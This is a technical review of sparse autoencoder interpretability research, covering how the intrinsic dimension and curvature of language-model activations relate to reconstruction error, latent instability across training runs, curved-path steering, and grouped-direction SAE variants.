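An SAE can also reduce the error by switching to different latents as it moves along the surface, which is the tiling of the previous section. Suppose it divides the surface into patches and the number of patches is proportional to $n$. The width of a patch then shrinks as $n^{-1/m}$, the miss at its edge as $n^{-2/m}$, and the squared error as

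$$\kappa^2 n^{-4/m},$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature. On this rough calculation, dimension sets the rate of improvement and curvature sets the amount of error at any given size. Quadrupling the dictionary removes 75% of the error on a four-dimensional surface but only 29% on a 16-dimensional one.

The dimensions of 15 to 26 measured at six Gemma layers would give an exponent $4/m$ between 0.27 and 0.15. This is close to the exponents of 0.23 to 0.12 measured in the 2B model, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The calculation treats the whole activation as one smooth surface and ignores the many ways patches can share latents.

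### A test on artificial surfaces

Since dimension and curvature rise together in Gemma, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in which they could vary the two independently. Each began as a flat cube of $m$ dimensions, with $m$ between 4 and 16, placed in a 128-dimensional space. They then bent it by adding 256 random waves:

$$x = Uz + \frac{a}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{256} v_j\cos(w_j\cdot z + \phi_j).$$

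The vector $z$ is the position in the cube, $U$ places the cube in the larger space, and the amplitude $a$ controls the bending. They left 13 of the manifolds flat. For every manifold, they trained SAEs of five sizes, from 256 to 4,096 latents, with exactly 32 latents active and the same stopping rule.

The main analysis covers the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, where 32 latents may be too few to follow the bending.

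| Result to explain | Dimension alone, $R^2$ | Curvature alone, $R^2$ | Both, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement with dictionary size | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error with the largest dictionary | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

This closely matches the rough calculation. Dimension mainly determines how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, while curvature affects the error left at 4,096 latents more than dimension does. On the flat manifolds, that remaining error was below 0.002% of the squared length.

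The experiment shows that intrinsic dimension can directly affect SAE results. But each artificial manifold is a single smooth surface, whereas a language-model activation may combine dozens of features that change from token to token. How well the result applies to Gemma depends on how closely its activations resemble such surfaces.

An appendix to the paper makes the stronger claim that curvature would leave some error even in an infinitely large dictionary with a fixed number of active latents. That doesn't follow for an ideal SAE, because an infinite dictionary could have a latent pointing towards every activation. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, saying that larger dictionaries reduce the error only slowly at sizes people can train and leaving open whether any would remain in the limit.

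### The floor at six layers

Gemma Scope has enough dictionary sizes to fit a floor at only three layers of each model. In both models, these layers rank in the same order by floor as by intrinsic dimension. Three layers can be ordered in six ways, so the chance of both models matching at random is one in 36. Curvature also ranks the layers in this order, so the floors can't show whether intrinsic dimension or curvature is responsible.

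At the three 2B layers, the exponent fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. With a floor in the formula, it was between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three. Nearly all of the difference between these layers therefore comes from the floor, and intrinsic dimension has no visible effect on the rate. The 9B results match the artificial experiment better, because the lowest rate is at layer 20, which has the highest intrinsic dimension of the three.

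These fits are less secure than they seem from the number of SAEs. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues removed 9% of the measurements, mostly from the two largest dictionary sizes, because the error had risen with dictionary size or the slope was implausible. The removal makes sense because the formula can't fit an error that rises with dictionary size, but it also hides some evidence against the formula.

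Those large dictionaries may do badly because they had too little training. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of training tokens a dictionary needs grows as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is its number of latents. If the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries finished learning in their 4 billion tokens, those with about a million latents needed about 60 billion but received 16 billion. On the same assumption, the 128,000-latent dictionaries used at every layer of the 9B model needed about 15 billion and received 8 billion.

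Zaher and colleagues argue that uneven training doesn't affect the finding that geometry predicts the exponent. They are right about prediction, but layers with more complex activations may also take longer to learn. If so, part of the apparent floor would disappear with more training.

### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

In earlier work, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE errors at the same six layers. They fitted a linear map from an activation $x$ to the SAE's error $x - \hat x$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. They called the rest nonlinear error.

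As dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given L0 at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. It fell somewhat at the other four layers, though fewer SAEs were available there. Layer 20 again stands out, which is consistent with the high floor found later, but the evidence is only partly independent because both studies used Gemma Scope SAEs.

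Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that the errors depend more on the particular activations than on how any one dictionary happened to train. Replacing the encoder with a slower procedure for choosing latents cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error.

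Some of the nonlinear error could still be features that the SAE hasn't learned. Engels and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on each part of the error from a 16,000-latent SAE at layer 20. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, while the one trained on the linear part left 54%. The nonlinear SAE's latents also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but the differences are small.

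Nonlinear error doesn't correspond exactly to curvature. Curvature produces nonlinear error only if the SAE misses different directions on different parts of the surface. If it missed the same bending direction everywhere, its error would be the activation's component in that direction, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Some of the effect of curvature could therefore be in the linearly predictable part of the error, which shrinks with dictionary size.

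Gao and colleagues instead attributed the floor to unstructured noise in the activations. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, the exponent was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Such noise is flat but has as many dimensions as the space. If it were weak relative to the rest of the activation, it would barely raise the TwoNN estimate, as with the short axes of an elongated cloud. A layer could then have a low measured dimension and a high floor without any curvature.

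But leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model worse at predicting text. Engels and colleagues inserted reconstructions into the 9B model and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

### Separate features could produce the same pattern

The Gemma results could also arise without curved features, if activations are sums of separate features with fixed directions. Suppose that middle layers have more features active on each token. Their intrinsic dimension would be higher because more feature strengths can vary. An SAE limited to 50 active latents would also have higher error, because it would leave out more of the active features. If many of the remaining features were rare, the error would fall only slowly as the dictionary grew.

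If this account is right, the differences in error between layers should shrink once the SAE has enough active latents. Zaher and colleagues found that the error varied across layers in much the same way at every L0 they examined, up to about 300. This is some evidence against the simplest form of the account, but an SAE whose latents don't match the true features could leave errors at any L0.

The strong results for curvature don't rule it out either, because multi-scale curvature can be positive for a flat set. A flat piece of about 20 dimensions captures most of the variance of 30 neighbours whatever the shape, because 30 neighbours can't spread over more than 30 directions, while 200 can spread over many more. In a flat cloud with 100 equally long axes, the share of variance outside the piece rises with the number of neighbours, as it would on a curved surface. The same could happen when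 neighbours lie on different flat pieces that meet.

In the Gemma results, SAEs have more trouble at layers where activations vary in more ways, both nearby and over somewhat larger distances, so the two measurements are probably related. The results don't show whether the additional variation comes from curved features, many separate features, or noise. The artificial manifolds don't settle that question, because the analysis there used the known amplitude of the bending instead of an estimate from neighbours.

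### Effective features in Pythia-70M

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compared SAE results with intrinsic dimension in another way. They added up each latent's strength over a large sample of text and divided by the total for all latents. If $p_i$ is the resulting share for latent $i$, the number of effective features is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

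Here $H$ is the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 70% of the total and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Rare and weak latents therefore add little to the count, so it needs no cutoff like those used for causally active latents.

In 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, the value of $F$ from an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with a value calculated from the network's own weights. But $F$ also depends on the SAE's settings. In another small network, $F$ kept growing with the dictionary size when the sparsity penalty was weak, but leveled off when the penalty was stronger. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using $F$ to compare networks or layers under identical settings, not as a literal count of features.

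They applied it to all six layers of Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs with 32,768 latents and 20,000 passages from the Pile. The feed-forward outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then the attention outputs. The number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before a final decline. At the peak, in the feed-forward output of layer 1, about 21,000 latents fired at least once. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features there, but a figure caption gives 10,000. Both counts are more than ten times the activation's 512 coordinates.

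Bereska and colleagues say this profile parallels the hunchback that Ansuini and colleagues found in intrinsic dimension. The match is loose, because Ansuini and colleagues studied image classifiers and neither group measured the intrinsic dimension of Pythia-70M. The hunchback also lacks this profile's second rise. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* reports TwoNN estimates for Pythia models that peak again near the end. These look more similar, but they come from the residual stream, while the largest values of $F$ are in the feed-forward outputs. With only six layers, it is also easy to find a rough resemblance between two profiles.

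Theory also gives little reason to expect the two quantities to match. $F$ describes how often and how strongly latents are active over a whole collection of text, so it is closer to the size of a dictionary than to the number of latents active on one token. In the example with 1,000 feature directions, using all of them equally gives $F = 1{,}000$ whether one or three are active at a time, but the intrinsic dimension is one in the first case and three in the second. $F$ also counts latents that always fire together as separate, although their strengths may add only one dimension in total.

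Intrinsic dimension and sparse-autoencoder feature counts could still rise and fall together in a real network if layers that use a wider range of features also have more of them active at once. Running TwoNN on the Pythia-70M activations that produced these counts would test this, with separate estimates for the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

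## What the two findings imply for interpretability methods

Low intrinsic dimension affects how researchers should group latents and steer models. But even if activations vary locally in only ten to a few tens of ways, that doesn't justify replacing a dictionary of a million entries with a few tens of coordinates.

### Keeping a few principal components

The usual way to reduce the number of coordinates is to project every activation onto the first few principal components. The number of components needed depends on the linear dimension, which Lee and colleagues measured at around 1,000. Ten components would keep only 1% of the variance of the one-dimensional curve described earlier, which has 1,000 coordinates.

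Even a projection that keeps 99% of the variance can lose a lot. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and that when it is active it contributes a tenth of the total variance. Averaged over all tokens, its share of the variance is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

If PCA keeps 99% of the variance in a model's activations, the 1% it discards equals the combined variance of 10,000 rare features that each contribute one millionth of the total. PCA could in principle delete all of these features, even though each is large when it occurs.

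The actual loss would probably be smaller, because superposed directions rarely lie entirely within the discarded part. If a feature points in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, keeping 1,000 components preserves about 43% of its squared length. The typical overlap between two such features, measured by cosine similarity, rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, so a probe could often still detect the feature. Keeping ten components preserves only 0.4% of the squared length and raises the typical overlap to 0.32, which makes different features very hard to tell apart. A rare feature that points away from all the common ones would lose more of its length than a random direction, since it hardly affects which components PCA keeps.

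Variance is also a poor guide to what the model uses. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into two parts. One part combined a few directions chosen for their effect on the words the model produces, and it held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. They also describe an opposite case from Braun and colleagues (2024), in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. SAEs that minimise squared error therefore share some of PCA's bias towards high-variance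 directions.

PCA works better on a narrow question. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which studies the characters that a chat model can play, reports that 4 to 19 components capture 70% of the variance among several hundred role vectors. These components may describe the model's persona well, but they explain only 19–34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses.

Low intrinsic dimension supports methods that choose a different flat space for each activation more than methods that use the same one for every activation. Dalili and Mahdavi sorted GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters, fitted 16 principal components to each cluster, and rebuilt new activations from up to 16 of these small spaces. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single projection onto 256 components. The comparison favours the local method because it can choose from 4,096 directions,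 but a dictionary is useful because it offers the same kind of choice.

### Latents that change between training runs

An SAE needs each activation to be close to a sum of a few fixed directions, but the activations as a whole don't need a low linear dimension. It can represent even a curved feature this way by tiling it, with different latents covering different parts of the curve. This makes the feature hard to recognize for people who read the latents one at a time. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives examples from Llama 3.1 8B, including one latent that responds to cold weather and another that responds to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't learn from either one that the latents lie at opposite ends of one temperature scale.

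Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features also help explain why SAEs with different random starting points learn different latents, because each training run may divide a curve differently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this instability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting values. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active on each token. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

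The unstable latents contributed less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, more than enough to offset the unstable latents' lower firing rate, and still did much less damage to both. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

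The individual unstable latents changed between runs, but they occupied much the same space each time. The effective dimension of that space was about 59–65% of the activation's 768 coordinates, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. This difference may be partly because there are only a fifth as many unstable latents, and fewer vectors fill a space less evenly. A shared space of more than 450 dimensions is far too large to be one curved feature, though it could contain many small ones.

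A toy experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows how such instability can arise. They built 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 features were fixed directions, so crowding can cause instability without any curvature.

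Simple circles probably can't explain the GPT-2 result. Suppose one SAE learns eight latents evenly spaced around a circle, and another learns the same eight rotated by 22.5 degrees, the largest possible mismatch. Each latent still has a cosine of 0.92 with its nearest counterpart, so all eight would count as stable. Even with only four latents in each set, all would just pass. If different tilings cause much of the measured instability, the features must have more dimensions than a circle, so that a coarse tiling leaves wider gaps.

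Instability also depends heavily on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

All five were trained on activations from the same layer, so the geometry of the activations can't be the only cause. The TopK results also make it harder to choose an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that many SAEs have too few active latents, but in this experiment each increase in L0 made TopK latents less reproducible. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

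Retraining an SAE to see which latents reappear is a useful check for anyone who uses them as evidence about a model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across runs, although their automatic descriptions could still score highly. They also built new dictionaries from the most reproducible latents of several runs. After brief training, these explained nearly as much variance as the original dictionaries. A direction's reappearance in every run still doesn't prove that the model uses it as a unit, since every run could divide the same structure in the same way.

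### Steering along a line or a curve

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs to change its output. The standard method adds a multiple of one direction, such as an SAE latent or the difference between two average activations. Bhalla and colleagues predict that steering with one latent will often fail when that latent covers only part of a curved feature, because adding its direction moves the activation off the curve.

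Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, and an activation starts at Monday. Adding a vector of length one that points from the centre towards Thursday moves the activation to a point in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but only 0.45 from the centre. Adding three times as much makes Thursday the nearest day, but leaves the activation 2.1 from the centre. Changing the amount added cannot move the activation along the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday.

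In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths through activation space in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages in a space of 64 principal components. They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve.

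At each step, the deviation from normal behaviour is the distance between the model's output probabilities and the nearest point on a second curve, which was fitted to the output probabilities the model gives without intervention. The table gives the total of these distances along the path, so a lower number means more natural behaviour.

| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
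| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path did better than the straight line by a factor of 2.8 on average. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curved path, but along the straight line probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes had more total probability than any single answer.

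Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting from a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the curve, but the activations it found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This makes it less likely that the curve is just a convenient way to draw the averages.

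*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model whose predictions follow a bell curve over numbers. Moving the activation in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 made the predictions far too spread out when their mean reached 500. Moving it along the curved path kept the spread close to its original value.

In these experiments, straight paths do worse than curved ones at intermediate points. Both paths in the Llama experiment end at the same average activation, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" could go there directly and wouldn't need the curve. The straight path also joined two known averages, which is probably a better intervention than adding one SAE latent. The results therefore support the geometric part of Bhalla and colleagues' prediction, but they don't measure how often single latents fail.

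### Giving each feature several directions

If one latent can't represent a curved feature, an SAE could assign a group of directions to it instead. Dalili and Mahdavi do this with Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA).

Their starting point is a calculation of how many latents an ordinary SAE needs for a feature that fills a $D$-dimensional subspace. If only $k$ latents may be active on the feature at once, and $k$ is less than $D$, the number needed to reach an error $\varepsilon$ is at least a constant times

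$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the feature's strength. For a six-dimensional feature with one latent active at a time, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 32. With three active it only doubles, and with six active, six latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

An SAE may learn extra latents even when it could use those six. For example, two latents at right angles can reconstruct every point of a feature that lies in a plane. Reconstructing a point halfway between them, at distance one from zero, takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A third latent pointing straight at that point would need a strength of only 1, so a penalty on total strength is lower with the third latent. This argument doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

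SASA removes this incentive by choosing whole groups. The encoder computes a vector of several numbers for each group, keeps the groups with the longest vectors, and sets the others to zero. The numbers in an active group can take any value, including negative ones. A further penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within each group.

On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 groups of six directions and kept 20 groups active, so each token was represented by 120 numbers. They compared this with three types of ordinary SAE that had the same number of directions and active numbers. Two of the measures in the comparison concern absorption, in which the main latent for a property does not activate in some cases where the property is present because another latent represents it there.

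| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance preserved by the reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automatic interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The third row is the most relevant to curved features because it shows whether the unit that detects weekdays can also be used to tell which weekday the text mentions. The ordinary SAEs could use up to six latents for this, so SASA's better result isn't simply due to having more numbers available.

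The result for concept families is less clear because the score counts a whole SASA group as one unit but counts ordinary latents individually. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, absorption of families rose to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary SAE. Average absorption of first letters rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. The first-letter test scores single numbers for every method, so the improvement there doesn't come from counting a group as one unit.

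SASA's reconstruction also loses 1.3% of the model's performance, about four times as much as the best ordinary SAE. And a group isn't always one feature, since one GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which lie in different regions of its six-dimensional space. Dalili and Mahdavi often had to inspect these spaces by hand, because the method doesn't find meaningful coordinates within a group.

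Another SAE variant keeps single directions but chooses them one after another. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an encoder that finds the best-matching latent, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Later choices then depend on earlier ones, which helps with hierarchies such as "pet" and "dog". Their evidence comes from artificial data and vision models. The improvement may be modest for language models if the dictionary stays the same, since a slower procedure for choosing latents made little difference to the Gemma SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested.

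### Grouping the latents of an existing dictionary

Training a new kind of SAE takes a lot of compute, so Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover curved features from ordinary SAE dictionaries. Engels and colleagues had done this by grouping latents with similar directions. This grouping can fail when a few nearly orthogonal latents span a feature, or when latents covering opposite sides of a curve point in very different directions.

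Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together. They record each latent as $s_i = 1$ when it is active and $s_i = -1$ when it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together after accounting for all the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that jointly span a feature should have positive couplings. Latents that each cover a different part of one curve should have negative couplings because, for example, a text that mentions Monday usually doesn't activate the latent for Thursday. The method therefore groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

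As a check, they took three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Couplings clearly separated the three sets, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but similarity of direction did not. This test is small, with only nine latents, and Engels and colleagues did find weekdays in other models by comparing directions.

The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, without any labels, when applied to a whole SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. It also found an unexpected group that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Its main advantage over methods that start with a known concept is that it can find structure nobody was looking for.

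However, Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround and warn that it is unreliable. Some latents respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the couplings, and a poor tiling produces poor groups. Scale is also a problem, because an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and most pairs of rare latents will hardly ever be active together. Finding a few convincing groups doesn't show how many of the others are spurious. Goodfire, the company behind this work, doesn't consider such processing the most efficient approach and is developing SAEs designed to find curved features directly.

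### When one direction is enough

Single directions are much easier to work with than curves. A researcher can find a direction from two sets of examples, test it by adding or removing it, and compare it with a random direction of the same length. To fit a curve, the researcher also has to choose coordinates, collect enough examples along its length, and decide how smooth it should be.

For many purposes, position on a curve doesn't matter. Dalili and Mahdavi steered Mistral 7B by adding one vector from the SASA group for months. The probability that the next word would be a month rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors raised it to at most 8.3%. The months form a ring in this model, but a single vector was enough to make it name some month. Properties that are either present or absent may have no curve. Costa and colleagues cite evidence that single directions represent many properties,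 including whether a model refuses an unsafe request.

This supports using single directions more than it supports using SAEs to find them. In one benchmark reviewed by Shi and colleagues, SAE latents detected concepts better than principal components or individual neurons did. But when researchers have labelled examples, simpler methods often do better. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs were not competitive with prompting or with differences between average activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary logistic regression outperformed classifiers built on SAE latents on average. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, as when Gurnee and colleagues used latents to discover how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters.

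The case for geometric units is strongest when a task depends on a value along a scale. In such tasks, curves made steering more natural, and groups of directions identified individual members of a family more accurately. But most of this evidence comes from days, months, ages and similar concepts, which researchers chose because they have an obvious order. Nobody knows what share of a model's features are like this. The advantage of a curve would also be clearer if researchers left some ages out when fitting it and then steered the model to those ages. For ages used in the fit, they could simply use the average activation instead of a curve.
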